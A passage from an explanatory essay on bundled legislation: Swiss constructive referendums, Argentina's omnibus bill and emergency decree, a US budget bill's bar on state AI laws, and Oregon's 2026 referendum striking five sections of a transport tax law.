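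Parliament had rewritten both proposals since their defeats. The tax measures were different, and the pension half no longer raised anyone's retirement age. Either half might therefore have passed on its own in 2019, even though the sequence looks like a textbook logroll. No one knows how many people voted Yes despite disliking one half, which was Rhinow's concern.

Parliament has since used the kind of linking clause that the court rejected in Neuchâtel. Swiss homeowners pay income tax on imputed rent, the amount their home would fetch if they let it. In December 2024 parliament voted to abolish this tax, on condition that voters also amended the constitution to let cantons levy a new tax on second homes. On September 28, 2025, about 58 percent of voters approved the amendment. The ballot question mentioned only second homes, but a Yes also abolished the tax on imputed rent, and nobody could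 vote for one without the other. The two measures were more closely related than company taxes and pensions, because mountain cantons with many holiday homes stood to lose revenue from the abolition.

One combination under discussion, raising value-added tax for both pensions and the army, has a weaker connection between its parts. In a 2026 legal opinion, Glaser examines whether parliament could join the two increases and considers separate but linked bills as an alternative.

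### A veto with an amendment attached

Some Swiss cantons have tried another remedy for bundling, the constructive referendum. Opponents of a law collect signatures for a counterproposal, which is the same law with one or more provisions changed. Voters can then keep most of the law and replace the provisions they dislike. The sponsors of the counterproposal, rather than parliament, decide which provisions to change.

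The Social Democrats proposed this for federal acts in an initiative they filed in 1997. Under the text in the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «Mehr Rechte für das Volk dank dem Referendum* (2000), 50,000 voters or eight cantons could demand a vote on a counterproposal if at least five percent of the members of either chamber had supported it, which meant ten in the lower house or three in the upper.

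The ballot would normally have offered two choices, the act or the counterproposal. Voters could have kept the old law only if other opponents had also collected 50,000 signatures for an ordinary referendum. Voters would then have answered three questions: whether to accept the act, whether to accept the counterproposal, and which should take effect if both won a majority.

The campaign's main example was a pension reform of the 1990s that introduced improvements for women, such as credits for raising children, but also raised their retirement age. *Konstruktives Referendum* (Mehr Rechte für das Volk! Ja, 2000), a collection of the campaign's arguments, argues that with a constructive referendum, voters could have kept the improvements and rejected the higher retirement age. It also points out that an ordinary referendum lets opponents who want opposite things combine to defeat a law without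 having to propose an alternative.

Justice minister Ruth Metzler-Arnold used the same reform to argue the other way. In *Ganzheitliche Reformen statt direktdemokratisches Flickwerk*, Metzler-Arnold (2000) said that the higher retirement age paid for the improvements, so a counterproposal without it would have left the pension scheme short of money. She argued more broadly that parties in parliament compromise because they fear losing the whole law in a popular vote, a danger she called the most important motor of Swiss consensus politics. In her view, if each party could reopen its own concessions afterwards, it would have less reason to make any. She conceded that a counterproposal might have saved two recent acts, on working hours and disability insurance, that voters had rejected.

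### Why the ballot design matters

Whether a counterproposal can break up a bargain depends partly on whether voters can also choose the old law. In the earlier example of three voters and two projects, voter 1 gains 100 from A, voter 2 gains 100 from B, and each project leaves the other two voters worse off by 1. Suppose parliament enacts both projects and an opponent proposes B alone.

If the ballot offers only these two versions, B alone wins two to one. Voter 2 still gains 100 but no longer loses from A, while voter 3 loses 1 instead of 2. Voter 1, who accepted B in return for A, is left with only the loss from B. Metzler-Arnold feared this kind of unravelling.

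The three-question ballot preserves the bargain. Voters 1 and 3 prefer the old law to B alone, so the counterproposal fails, while voters 1 and 2 approve the full package. The same ballot would still remove the rider in Gilbert's committee example, where all ten people prefer provision A to the old law and seven prefer A alone to A and B together.

The protection is weaker when a coalition has more votes than it needs. If four of five voters each have a project like these, a counterproposal that drops one of the four beats the old law by three votes to two and beats the full package by four to one.

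These calculations assume that people vote honestly and have separable preferences. The pension reform did not fit the second assumption, because the improvements needed the money saved by the higher retirement age.

### The 2000 vote and a later test

More than 100 members of parliament joined the Parlamentarierkomitee „Nein zur Rosinenpicker-Demokratie“ ("No to cherry-picker democracy") (2000). On September 24, 2000, the initiative lost in every canton, by 1,308,030 votes to 676,776 in the official count (Bundesrat 2001). The campaign had attracted little interest. Menzi (2010), in *Volk will nicht mehr Rechte*, reports that even Social Democratic sympathizers were divided equally, and that opponents often gave complexity as their reason.

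A later dispute suggests how much delay whole-law votes can cause. In March 2021, 64 percent of voters rejected an act that would have let private companies issue electronic identity documents. According to Année Politique Suisse's *Einführung eines konstruktiven Referendums*, the Social Democrat Cédric Wermuth argued in parliament that everyone agreed such a document was needed, and that a counterproposal for a state-run version would have avoided the delay. Parliament still declined to introduce the constructive referendum. It then wrote a state-run version, which voters approved in September 2025, four and a half years after the first vote. Only 50.4 percent voted in favor, so the same version might not have won in 2021.

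### Bern, Nidwalden and Zurich

Nidwalden introduced the constructive referendum when it abolished its open-air citizens' assembly in 1996. Citizens at the assembly had been able to propose amendments as well as vote, and the canton wanted to keep that right at the ballot box. Glarus still has an assembly, where a single voter can propose an amendment.

Bern adopted the constructive referendum in its new constitution of 1993. By April 2022, voters there had decided eleven cases, and the counterproposal had won seven, according to Année Politique Suisse's *Konstruktives Referendum* (2022). The following month, 85.4 percent voted to give citizens' counterproposals priority over alternatives written by the cantonal parliament (Staatskanzlei des Kantons Bern, *Kantonale Volksabstimmung 15.05.2022*, 2022). The seven wins show that a majority often wanted something closer to the counterproposal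 than to parliament's text. They are weaker evidence about acts in general, because sponsors choose the acts they think they can beat.

Zurich's experience was very different. From 2006, 3,000 voters could submit a counterproposal within 60 days of an act's publication. The canton's constitutional drafters hoped this would keep voters from rejecting an entire law over one *Schicksalsparagraf*, a clause that seals the law's fate. The Kantonsrat Zürich's *Beschluss des Kantonsrates über die parlamentarische Initiative KR-Nr. 323/2009* (2011) lists eight counterproposals in the first five and a half years. Voters had rejected all five that reached a vote.

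The most troublesome case began in March 2009, when the cantonal parliament cut the top rate of income tax from 13 to 11 percent as part of a wider tax act. The Green Liberals proposed 12 percent instead and added a change to the funding of local roads. The Social Democrats wanted to keep the top rate at 13 percent and give families a tax credit for each child. Parliament declared the Green Liberals' counterproposal invalid, and the Federal Supreme Court restored its tax provision but not the one on roads. The vote took place in May 2011, more than two years after parliament passed the act.

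The canton's government, the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, then had to design a ballot for three rival texts. In *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 15. Mai 2011 über die Änderung des Steuergesetzes* (2011), it considered asking voters for a Yes or No on each text and adopting the one with the most Yes votes. It used an example with an initiative and a counterproposal to show how this could go wrong.

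| | Vote on the initiative | Vote on the counterproposal |
|---|---|---|
| 900 voters who prefer the initiative, then the counterproposal, then the old law | Yes | Yes |
| 100 voters who prefer the counterproposal, then the old law, then the initiative | No | Yes |
| Total Yes votes | 900 | 1,000 |

The counterproposal wins although nine tenths of the voters prefer the initiative. The 900 cannot express that preference because they approve of both texts. Asking voters to compare each pair of texts solves this problem but lengthens the ballot. Two texts require three questions, three texts require six, and four would require ten.

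Zurich's voters therefore answered six questions about one tax law. They rejected all three texts, so the old law stayed in force, which was the outcome that supporters of the constructive referendum most wanted to avoid.

A committee of the cantonal parliament recommended abolition that October, and the government agreed. Many voters had found it a burden to answer six questions, and the low signature threshold made further ballots of that kind likely. Political parties had sponsored five of the eight counterproposals, often to revive demands that had already failed in parliament. Parliament could not revise its act in response or offer its own counterproposal.

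There is less evidence for the charge that counterproposals undid compromises, since none of the five had won. Counterproposals may still have weakened compromises earlier, if parties conceded less because they expected to reopen the deal, but the report doesn't measure this. The government admitted that the problems might be temporary because the instrument was new, and a minority of the committee wanted to wait for more experience. Voters abolished the instrument on September 23, 2012.

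## Omnibus laws in Argentina and the United States: whole votes and clause votes

Legislators, like voters, may judge a long text as a whole or in parts, and Argentina's Congress recently did both with President Javier Milei's program. Milei took office on December 10, 2023, promising to deregulate the economy, and by the end of the month he had put his plans into emergency decree 70/2023, with 366 articles, and an omnibus bill with 664. Congress could vote on the bill clause by clause, but it could only accept or reject the decree whole. The bill collapsed within six weeks, while most of the decree was still in force nearly three years later.

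### The bill loses its clauses

Argentina's lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, votes on a bill "in general" and then on its articles "in particular". A member who votes Yes in general accepts the idea of the bill but can still oppose any part of it later. This Yes is therefore a weaker commitment than a Yes in a Swiss referendum, where no second vote follows.

Before the first vote, the government dropped a chapter on taxes, a new electoral system and changes to the protection of forests and glaciers, which left more than 386 articles, according to the business newspaper El Cronista. Deputies approved this version as a whole on February 2, 2024, as the Buenos Aires Times reported in *Milei's omnibus reform clears first congressional hurdle as lower house backs bill* (2024). They began voting on its articles four days later. The table combines El Cronista's figures with two official roll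 calls, both titled *Votación Nominal* (Cámara de Diputados, 2024).

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The bill in general | 144 | 109 |
| Declaring an emergency in six policy areas | 134 | 121 |
| Lending the president lawmaking powers for a year | 134 | 119 |
| The terms of those powers | 132 | 122 |
| Power to change or abolish public trust funds | 112 | 144 |
| Reorganizing the state, clause c | 98 | 154 |
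| Reorganizing the state, clause e | 101 | 152 |

The votes on individual clauses revealed differences that the general vote had not. Only 98 deputies voted for clause c, so at least 46 of the 144 who had backed the bill in general did not back this part of it. Some deputies also treated the clauses differently. Nine switched sides between the vote on clause c at 6:16 in the evening and the vote on clause e at 6:22, six toward the government and three away from it. The Radical Civic Union, a centrist party whose votes the government needed, split 13 to 20 on clause c and 16 to 18 on clause e.

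Concessions on the floor did not always save a clause. Nicolás Massot, from another centrist bloc, asked the government to exempt two trust funds that mattered to provincial governors. The government agreed, but the chamber still struck the entire clause.

The government had lost six of twelve votes, and deputies had yet to vote on privatizing state companies. Oscar Zago, who led the governing bloc, then moved to send the bill back to committee. Under article 155 of the chamber's rules, a bill that returns to committee starts again as if deputies had never approved any of it. Zago later admitted that he had misunderstood this, according to El Cronista. *Parliamentarian setback for Milei's Omnibus Law bill* (MercoPress, 2024) reports that the interior minister insisted on television that the general approval still stood, until someone read him article 155.

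Votes on clauses also put each member's position on record, and the government used this. El Cronista reported that the president's office published the names of deputies who had voted "against the people", and that Milei shared the list as one of loyalists and traitors. A member who dislikes one part of a popular package can escape blame by voting for the whole, but has to take a side in public if that part is voted on separately.

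### The shorter bill

Zago said that the government might split the bill into three or four laws, according to the newspaper La Voz. Instead, the government submitted one bill of 232 articles and a separate tax bill. On April 30, deputies approved the shorter omnibus bill by 142 votes to 106, and La Voz reported that this time every article passed. The opposition also restored a chapter on tobacco taxes that the government had removed.

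The chapter on reorganizing the state, which had caused the first version to fail, now listed agencies that the president could not dissolve. They included the drug regulator and the national research council, El Cronista reported. In June the Senate split 36 to 36 on an amended text, and the vice president broke the tie. Deputies gave final approval by 147 to 107 at the end of the month, according to Wikipedia's *Argentine Omnibus bill proposed by Javier Milei in 2023*.

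In February, deputies voted on individual clauses within an article, but in April they voted mostly by chapter. A single Cámara de Diputados roll call in April covered articles 66 to 75, so a member who disliked one of those ten articles had to weigh it against the other nine. The second bill was also shorter and contained more concessions to its critics, so its success doesn't show which of these changes mattered most.

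### A decree that Congress may not amend

Argentina's constitution allows the president to issue emergency decrees with the force of law. Milei issued decree 70/2023 on December 20, and it took effect nine days later, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *One-two punch for Milei as Senate votes down mega-decree*. It changed or repealed laws on labor, mining, energy, health, air travel, sports clubs and much else.

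The Congreso de la Nación's *Ley 26.122* (2006) sets the procedure for reviewing such decrees. A committee of eight deputies and eight senators has ten working days to give an opinion, and each chamber then votes. Article 23 forbids the chambers to amend, add to or delete from the text, so they can only accept or reject it. Under article 24, a decree falls only if both chambers reject it, and even then people keep any rights they acquired while it was in force. The law requires the chambers to act immediately but sets no date on which a decree lapses if they don't.

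| | Omnibus bill | Decree 70/2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | After both chambers approve it | Before either chamber votes |
| If one chamber does nothing | It does not become law | It stays in force |
| Smallest part Congress can strike | A clause | The whole decree |

Article 23 gives Congress the kind of veto over decrees that Swiss voters have over federal acts, except that a decree is already in force when Congress considers it.

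The Senate rejected decree 70/2023 on March 14, 2024, by 42 votes to 25, with four abstentions, the German broadcaster DW reported. The decree stayed in force because it needed no approval and could be ended only if the Chamber of Deputies also rejected it, and the Chamber did not vote. The ban on amendments does not explain this result, since an ordinary bill that lost by 42 to 25 in the Senate would have failed whether senators voted on it whole or in parts.

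Presidents had relied on this advantage for years. The lawyer Santiago Castro Videla told La Voz that they issued 880 emergency decrees between the constitutional reform of 1994 and the end of 2023, and that Congress overturned none of them. Congress first overturned one in September 2024. That decree only gave the intelligence agency an extra 100 billion pesos, so members who objected to the money lost nothing else by rejecting it. The theory of bundling would predict this result, but one case is weak evidence.

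Article 25 of Law 26.122 preserves Congress's ordinary power to repeal single articles of a decree by passing a new law. But the president who wrote the decree can veto that law, and Congress then needs two thirds of the votes in each chamber to override him. Opponents can therefore reject a whole decree by simple majorities, but they may need two-thirds majorities to remove one article.

### Attempts to change the rule

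Members of Congress have tried repeatedly to rewrite the 2006 law. The Cámara de Diputados' *Orden del Día Nº 573* (2024), a committee report from November, brought together at least seven earlier bills, but the committees still disagreed and issued one majority opinion and three competing minority opinions.

The most serious attempt came in 2025. The Senate passed a reform by 56 votes to 8, with support from members of a party allied to the government, according to El Cronista. Its central article would have made a decree lapse unless both chambers approved it within 90 days, so inaction by Congress would have ended a decree instead of preserving it.

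In October 2025 the Chamber of Deputies approved the reform as a whole by 140 votes to 80, with 17 abstentions. It then rejected the central article in the article-by-article vote, and the bill had to go back to the Senate, El Cronista reported. Like Milei's first omnibus bill, the reform won a clear majority as a whole, but one of its most important parts did not. A year later, the opponents of decree 70/2023 were still seeking the second rejection that the 2006 law requires.

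They came close on October 15, 2026. The dispute began over one article, which had repealed limits on selling land to foreigners. In late September the Supreme Court let that repeal stand, and the opposition called a session to reject the entire decree. On October 9 the court reversed course and suspended the article. The day before the session, the governing party agreed with its allies to put a cap on foreign ownership into a separate property bill. Millenaar (2026), in *Con el quórum en duda, la oposición buscará derogar el DNU 70*, describes the agreement as an attempt to draw support away from the session.

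The opposition had also bundled issues. It put household debt and support for people with disabilities on the same agenda as the decree, to attract parties that did not all want to bring down the whole decree. The session needed 129 deputies, but only 121 came, as Muñoz (2026) reported in *Ocho bancas salvaron al DNU 70 en Diputados*. Martín Menem, the president of the chamber and a member of the governing party, then announced a session on disability and debt without the decree. He also said his party was considering turning parts of the deregulation into ordinary laws, as Sturtz (2026) reported in *Martín Menem defendió el DNU 70 tras la sesión fallida en Diputados*.

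The ban on amendments probably did matter here. Someone who objected only to foreign land purchases had to consider everything else that would change if the decree fell. *Las regulaciones que volverían a regir si Diputados rechaza el DNU 70/23* (Chmois, 2026) lists old rules that would return, including rules on the supply of goods, internet services and foreign trade. Businesses had worked without those rules for almost three years, so returning to them, the fall-back in Romer and Rosenthal's terms, had become more disruptive. The decree could therefore carry more unpopular articles.

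But the failed session has other possible explanations. Muñoz notes that several absent deputies had ties to governors who were negotiating with the national government. Some of them may have stayed away for reasons unrelated to the decree's contents.

### A bar on state AI laws inside a budget bill

On May 22, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill of more than a thousand pages by 215 votes to 214. The bill was mainly about taxes, health care and border enforcement, but a short section would have barred states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. Members could not offer amendments on the floor, so the full House never voted on that section alone.

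At least one member who voted Yes did not know the section was in the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said so in early June and added that she would have voted No. The bill passed by one vote, so her No would have defeated it. House leaders would probably have dropped the section before the vote if she had raised it in time.

The section's supporters had good reason to use a budget bill. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, but a bill under the budget procedure called reconciliation needs only a simple majority. Provisions in a reconciliation bill must affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made the bar a condition that states would have to meet to receive certain federal broadband money.

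Reconciliation also lets senators force votes on almost any number of amendments. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, had negotiated a five-year version of the bar with Cruz that included some exceptions. She abandoned it a day later and proposed removing the bar altogether. Early on July 1, the Senate adopted her amendment 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep the bar.

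The House vote did not measure support for the section. Anyone who counted the 215 Yes votes as support for it would have been wrong about Greene and perhaps about many others. The Senate vote doesn't settle how the House would have voted on the section alone, because it took place in a different chamber and on a version that Cruz had changed.

Some of the 99 senators who voted to remove the bar may not have opposed it. Cruz had been its leading advocate, yet he voted to remove it. Once Blackburn's support was gone and the result was clear, voting for the bar was politically damaging and could not change the outcome. The separate vote therefore probably exaggerated the opposition that the package vote had hidden. It still showed that the bar could not win a Senate majority by itself, which was what mattered for the law.

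Supporters of limits on state AI laws kept looking for another bill to attach them to. In late 2025, House leaders considered adding the limits to the defense bill that Congress passes every year, but left them out after objections from both parties.

### The case for omnibus bills

The best argument for an omnibus bill is that it protects bargains like the one in Hasen and Matsusaka's example, which fail when each part is voted on separately. Zago described the defeat of February 2024 as the failure of such a bargain. He told El Cronista that deputies who answered to provincial governors had promised that morning to support certain articles and then voted against them. "The governors did not keep their word," he said in the chamber. On this account, a single vote on the whole text would have held those deputies to the deal.

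There may have been no finished deal to protect. The governors wanted a share of a tax on foreign currency purchases to make up for income tax revenue they had lost the year before. The government had not agreed to this when the clause votes began, and *"Omnibus Law" had not enough support*, from the state broadcaster's RAE Argentina to the World, lists the missing agreement among the reasons for the defeat. Some of the 144 deputies may also have voted for the bill as a whole only because they knew they could oppose particular articles later. They might have rejected the entire bill if there had been only one final vote.

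The April bill suggests that a bargain can survive separate votes if the text contains the concessions. Members who cared about the research council could see it on the list of protected agencies, and the chapter passed. But deputies were by then voting on whole chapters, so they had fewer chances to reject parts of the deal.

The American bill offers a better test of whether a provision belongs to a bargain. If somebody had supported the bill in exchange for the bar on state AI laws, removing the bar should have lost votes, and the bill had none to spare. The Senate passed the rest by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, and the House accepted the Senate's version by 218 to 214. The bar was therefore not needed to pass the bill, at least by the end. This is some of the information that Gilbert's observer lacks when trying to tell a rider from a logroll. It is not conclusive,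 because the Senate had changed many other provisions and someone who lost the AI clause may have gained elsewhere.

Omnibus bills are also supposed to save time, since one debate and one set of votes replace dozens. Argentina's first attempt took more than 60 hours of debate and produced no law, and it took six months to get from that first bill to final passage. Separate bills covering all 664 articles might well have taken longer, and many would never have reached a vote. Yet part of the speed came from giving members less time to read. Deputies received the final text of the first bill only on the second day of debate, according to the Buenos Aires Times, and Greene discovered the AI section after she had voted for it. The decree was faster than either bill because it took effect before any legislator voted.

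A package can also compensate people who would lose from one of its parts. The Argentine governors eventually got some compensation for their lost revenue, but through a separate tax bill. It restored income tax on higher wages, and the national government shares the proceeds with the provinces. Deputies passed it in the same session as the final omnibus. Defenders of packages warn that legislators can reject compensation when it is in a separate bill. The Senate had removed the income tax, and deputies restored it by 136 votes to 116. Compensation can therefore work across two laws if the same majority is willing to pass both.

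The American negotiations suggest that separate votes can even encourage a measure's supporters to compensate its opponents. Cruz had to offer Blackburn exceptions and a shorter term in the Senate, where any member could force a vote on the AI bar alone. Its supporters did not have to offer opponents anything in the House, where it could pass unnoticed inside a package.

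## Oregon 2026: citizens strike five sections of a transport law

Senator Blackburn could force a vote on one section of a budget bill because she sat in the Senate. Oregon gives a similar power to anyone who collects enough signatures after a bill becomes law.

Oregon's constitution lets the people approve or reject "any Act, or part thereof" that the legislature passes. The state adopted the initiative and referendum in 1902. In 1906 voters approved an amendment that also allowed a referendum against "one or more items, sections, or parts" of an act, and provided that such a petition would not delay the rest. The present wording dates from 1968.

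Petitioners must submit signatures equal to four percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor within 90 days after the legislative session ends. Legislators can prevent a petition against an act by declaring an emergency, which makes the act take effect at once, but the constitution forbids this for tax acts. Citizens can therefore always petition against a new tax, but they may not be able to petition against the spending it pays for if legislators put that spending in a separate bill.

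### A law of about a hundred sections

Oregon pays for its roads largely through the gas tax, which brings in less as cars burn less fuel. By 2025 the Oregon Department of Transportation had a deficit of roughly $350 million that threatened hundreds of layoffs, as Aton (2025) reported in *Oregon legislators raise gas tax, add EV fee*. Governor Tina Kotek, a Democrat, called a special session, and the legislature passed House Bill 3991. Oregon requires a three-fifths vote in each chamber for bills that raise revenue, and this one got exactly that, with 36 of 60 votes in the House and 18 of 30 in the Senate.

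In *HB 3991 A Staff Measure Summary*, Brennan (2025) describes 102 sections, most of which do not raise taxes. The table lists the main provisions and what happened to each.

| Provision | Change in the act | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gas tax | From 40 to 46 cents a gallon | Struck |
| Registration of a passenger car | From $43 to $85 a year | Struck |
| Title fee for a passenger car | From $77 to $216 | Struck |
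| Payroll tax for public transit | From 0.1 to 0.2 percent until 2028 | Struck |
| Extra registration fee for electric cars and those that get at least 40 miles per gallon | $30 a year more | Kept |
| Per-mile charge for electric and hybrid cars | Compulsory in stages from July 2027 | Kept |
| Taxes on heavy trucks | New rates | Kept |
| Highway toll program | Repealed | Kept |
| Oversight of the transportation department | Regular audits, and a director whom the governor appoints | Kept |
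| Roadside rest areas | From $9.16 million to $12.16 million a year | Kept |

### From petition to vote

Kotek signed the act on November 7, 2025. Three days later two Republican legislators, Senator Bruce Starr and Representative Ed Diehl, and Jason Williams of the Taxpayer Association of Oregon filed a petition against the five sections that contained the first four increases in the table. The sponsors' thirteen weeks had begun when the session ended on October 1, so they had already lost more than five of them.

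They still turned in 250,949 signatures. Ballotpedia News' *Oregon voters to decide on veto referendum* reports that they needed 78,116 and that state officials found 163,451 valid. The petition suspended the five sections, which were due to take effect on January 1, 2026. The rest of the act took effect that day.

A week later Kotek asked the legislature to repeal the whole act. She said that keeping what was left would make the department "absorb implementation costs without new resources". Starr replied that she was trying to save face, according to *Oregon Referendum 120*, an article in the online encyclopedia Ballotpedia.

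Legislators kept the act, but the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1599* (2026) moved the vote on it from November, when Kotek would be running for reelection, to the May 19 primary. The bill passed 17 to 13 in the Senate and 31 to 20 in the House. The petition's sponsors sued, arguing that the change violated the state constitution, but a county judge upheld it.

OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, reported on election night that the Secretary of State's early returns showed more than 83 percent against the measure. With 935,854 votes counted, there were 779,968 No votes and 155,886 Yes votes, according to Right Now Oregon's *Oregonians overwhelmingly reject Governor Kotek's signature gas tax increase* (2026). Turnout in the primary was about 40 percent, according to unofficial figures in the League of Oregon Cities' *May 19, 2026 Election Report* (2026).

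### One answer for four increases

The petition was itself a package, because its sponsors put all five sections into one question. Oregon's constitution let the sponsors choose which sections of the law to refer, but voters could only answer Yes or No to all five together. They could not, for example, keep the gas tax and strike the payroll tax.

Even this result is poor evidence about the separate increases. Under the assumptions Jones and colleagues use, a No share above five sixths (83.3 percent) guarantees that at least one part of a five-part bundle lacks majority support. The No share in May was almost exactly at that threshold.

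More than one of the increases was probably unpopular. In November 2026, the town of La Grande voted on a five-cent local gas tax as a standalone measure, and about 70 percent of voters rejected it, as OPB reported in *La Grande's gas tax defeat echoes Oregon's rejection of state transportation funding* (2026). But this was only one town's vote on a local tax.

The timing also hurt the measure, and the same increases might have lost by less in another year. Gas prices had soared during the war with Iran, and Democrats acknowledged that the date was unfavorable, according to ABC News' *Oregon voters reject Democrats' gas tax increase*. As of April, Ballotpedia had found no committee campaigning for a Yes vote, while the opponents' committee had reported about $243,000 in contributions.

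A veto of the whole act would probably have struck the taxes too. They would have survived only if about two in five No voters had valued the audits, the repeal of tolls or some other provision enough to vote Yes instead. The main effect of letting citizens veto individual sections was therefore probably to save the rest of the act.

### Keeping the benefit and striking the cost

Critics object that partial vetoes let voters keep a law's benefits and refuse to pay for them. This can do harm. Suppose an act requires road repairs worth $100 a year to each household and imposes an $80 tax to pay for them. If voters can strike only the whole act, they must choose between a net gain of $20 and nothing, so they keep the act.

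If they can strike the tax alone, the duty to repair the roads remains, and the road agency has to find $80 per household elsewhere. The result depends on what it cuts:

- If it cuts programs that are worth only $30 to each household, the household ends up $70 better off than before the act. That beats the $20 it would have gained by paying the tax.
- If it cuts snow plowing worth $110, the household ends up $10 worse off than with no act at all.

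The ballot asks only about the tax, so voters have to guess what the agency will cut, and the two sides in Oregon disagreed about this. Diehl complained that the state was paying for electric car chargers, a social equity office and reserves for projects that would never go ahead as designed. Fire chiefs who supported the funding argued that road crews are part of the emergency response system. A rural transit district said that state money made up nearly 60 percent of its operating budget and warned that reductions would force it to cut services.

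Most of the spending in House Bill 3991 ended when its funding was removed. The Oregon Legislature's draft estimate, *Referendum Petition 2026-302* (2026), put the lost fuel, registration and title revenue at an average of $391 million a year through 2035. The act gave half of this money to the state, 30 percent to counties and 20 percent to cities. These were shares rather than fixed sums, so the obligation to pay them ended with the revenue. The extra payroll tax would have raised $118 million for public transit in fiscal year 2027, and the obligation to spend that money ended in the same way.

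Fixed duties survived the vote. The agency that runs roadside rest areas still gets an extra $3 million a year from the State Highway Fund, although the vote took away the fund's new revenue. The transportation department must still follow the new oversight rules and set up the compulsory per-mile charge, though the charge should eventually bring in money. The Oregon Legislative Fiscal Office's *Fiscal Impact of Proposed Legislation* (2025) had included the operational costs of implementing the law among the act's effects on the department. Kotek gave these costs as a reason for repealing the rest of the act.

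The objection is therefore sound but explains little of Oregon's shortfall. Most of the missing money was for plowing, patching and other services that the department provided before the act. Any veto that removed the taxes would have left those services short of money, whether it struck five sections or the whole act.

### Who still pays

The surviving parts of the act included burdens as well as benefits. Drivers of ordinary gasoline cars avoided every increase in the table, but owners of electric and very efficient cars still pay the extra $30. The petition's sponsors left that fee out, so voters had no chance to strike it. Petitioners who want to win have a reason to target taxes that most people pay and leave out those that only a few pay, which they cannot do when a veto must cover the whole law.

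The vote also upset the balance between what cars and trucks pay for Oregon's roads. The state tries to divide the cost fairly between light and heavy vehicles, and Brennan notes that past increases in the gas tax came with matching increases for trucks. In 2026 voters removed the increases for cars, but the new truck rates remained. Under another surviving section, if the legislature lets the two groups' shares drift too far apart from 2030 onward, a state department must lower the truck rates or the fuel tax until the shares are close again.

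### How the state covered the gap

In early 2026, before the vote, legislators passed two bills to close a $297 million gap in the transportation department's budget for maintenance and operations. According to the Oregon Department of Transportation's *House Bill 3991*, the bills made some cuts and redirected money from other state transportation programs and projects. They prevented layoffs and deep cuts for the rest of the 2025–27 budget period but did not fix the longer-term decline in revenue.

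The rescue also changed the choice voters faced in May. If the legislature had done nothing, a No might have meant layoffs within months. After the two bills, a No meant existing services would continue for about another year while officials looked for a different plan. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, legislators had raised the fall-back, which made voters less likely to approve the tax increases. They had few alternatives, because doing nothing would have put the services at risk.

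Cities and counties lost the extra money they had expected, according to Salem Reporter's *Oregon voters overwhelmingly rejecting hikes to gas tax and vehicle fees*. Kotek has since convened a group of experts and road users to recommend a new funding plan for the legislature's 2027 session.

### The funding that voters kept

Oregon voters had previously rejected an attempt to strike a program's funding while keeping the program. A 2017 act, House Bill 2391, paid for the state's expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, partly through charges on health insurance and on some hospitals' revenue. Opponents petitioned against those charges but not the rest of the act. In January 2018, about 62 percent of voters approved Measure 101, which kept the charges.

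The two votes differed in who would pay and what a No vote would cost the state. The health charges initially fell on insurers and hospitals, and hospitals backed the Yes campaign. Each dollar the state lost to a No vote would also have cost it federal matching money. In 2026, every driver could see the increase in the price of gas and registration, and no organized campaign defended it.

The health vote shows that voters sometimes protect a program's funding even when the ballot question is only about the cost. It also suggests that they need to know what the money buys. But the two votes differ in so many ways that it's hard to say which difference mattered.

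### Redrafting and conditions

Defenders of partial vetoes reply that the legislature can repair whatever the voters leave behind. A simple majority can, for example, take back the extra $3 million for rest areas if it no longer seems justified. Kotek went much further and proposed repealing the rest of the act. Raising new money for the duties left unfunded is harder, because it again needs three fifths of each chamber, and the 2025 act passed with no votes to spare.

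Legislators can also plan for a veto when they write the act. This act set the new per-mile charge at five percent of the gas tax, so the charge adjusted automatically when voters struck the gas tax increase, which was in a different section. The charge is 2 cents a mile, and would have been 2.3 cents with the increase. Legislators may not have intended this, but they could have written the section on rest areas the same way, promising the additional $3 million only in years when the higher gas tax was in force.

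A condition like this protects a bargain of the kind in Hasen and Matsusaka's example, because neither side can keep its half after the other has lost. House Bill 3991 may have contained such bargains. It passed with the minimum number of votes, so any member who supported the taxes only in return for audits or an end to tolls could have decided the outcome. After the referendum, the audits and the repeal of tolls remained without the taxes. (The repeal was worth less than it sounds, since Oregon had never begun to collect those tolls.)

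But drafters can abuse conditions. If the act had said that tolls would return unless voters kept the gas tax, voters would again have faced a package, even though they could strike individual parts. A legislature could tie every popular provision to an unpopular tax this way and turn a partial veto back into a veto of the whole law. The Swiss court's objection to linking company taxes and childcare in Neuchâtel also applies here. A condition is easiest to defend when it joins a particular expense to the revenue that pays for it.

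A separate clause linking the spending to the tax is itself part of the act, so petitioners could try to strike it along with the tax and leave the spending in force. Drafters can make this harder by writing the condition into the spending section, so that striking the section also removes the money. This fails if petitioners can strike single words, as voters in Italy can.

### Partial vetoes in other states

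Citizens can start a veto referendum in 23 states, according to Ballotpedia. The constitutions of Oregon and eight other states (Arizona, California, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Nebraska, North Dakota and Washington) allow a referendum on part of an act. Ohio's mentions a section of a law or an item that appropriates money.

In Nebraska in 2024, striking one section of an act produced a result that vetoing the whole act could not have. The first section of the act, passed by the legislature, provided $10 million a year for private-school scholarships. Other sections repealed an older scholarship program that relied on tax credits. Opponents of both programs petitioned against the first section only, and voters struck it in November. The repeal stood, so the state had neither program. Vetoing the entire act would have restored the older one.

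Opponents of public money for private schools got what they wanted. Legislators had repealed the old program to replace it, but the vote blocked the replacement and left the repeal in place. Whether that is a defect depends on what voters understood and wanted, since a majority may have been glad to end both programs.

### Who describes the part on the ballot

More referendums may follow in Oregon. *Could the referendum process be the new Oregon way?* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that a new conservative-led organization has pledged to use initiatives and referendums against Democratic policies. On December 1, 2026, Democrats on a Senate committee advanced a proposal to give legislators more control over how ballots describe some measures, including referendums, and they plan to consider it in the session that begins in January (The Daily Chronicle, *Oregon Dems seek more control over ballot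 referrals*, 2026).

*Oregon Voters Shot Down a Gas Tax Hike. Democrats Didn't Like That* (Curtis, 2026) gives the opponents' account of the proposal. By this account, a committee of legislators would write ballot titles instead of the attorney general, would not have to publish a draft first, and could ignore the usual word limits. Voters would have five business days instead of ten to challenge a title in the state supreme court. The proposal also has an emergency clause, which would protect it from a referendum.

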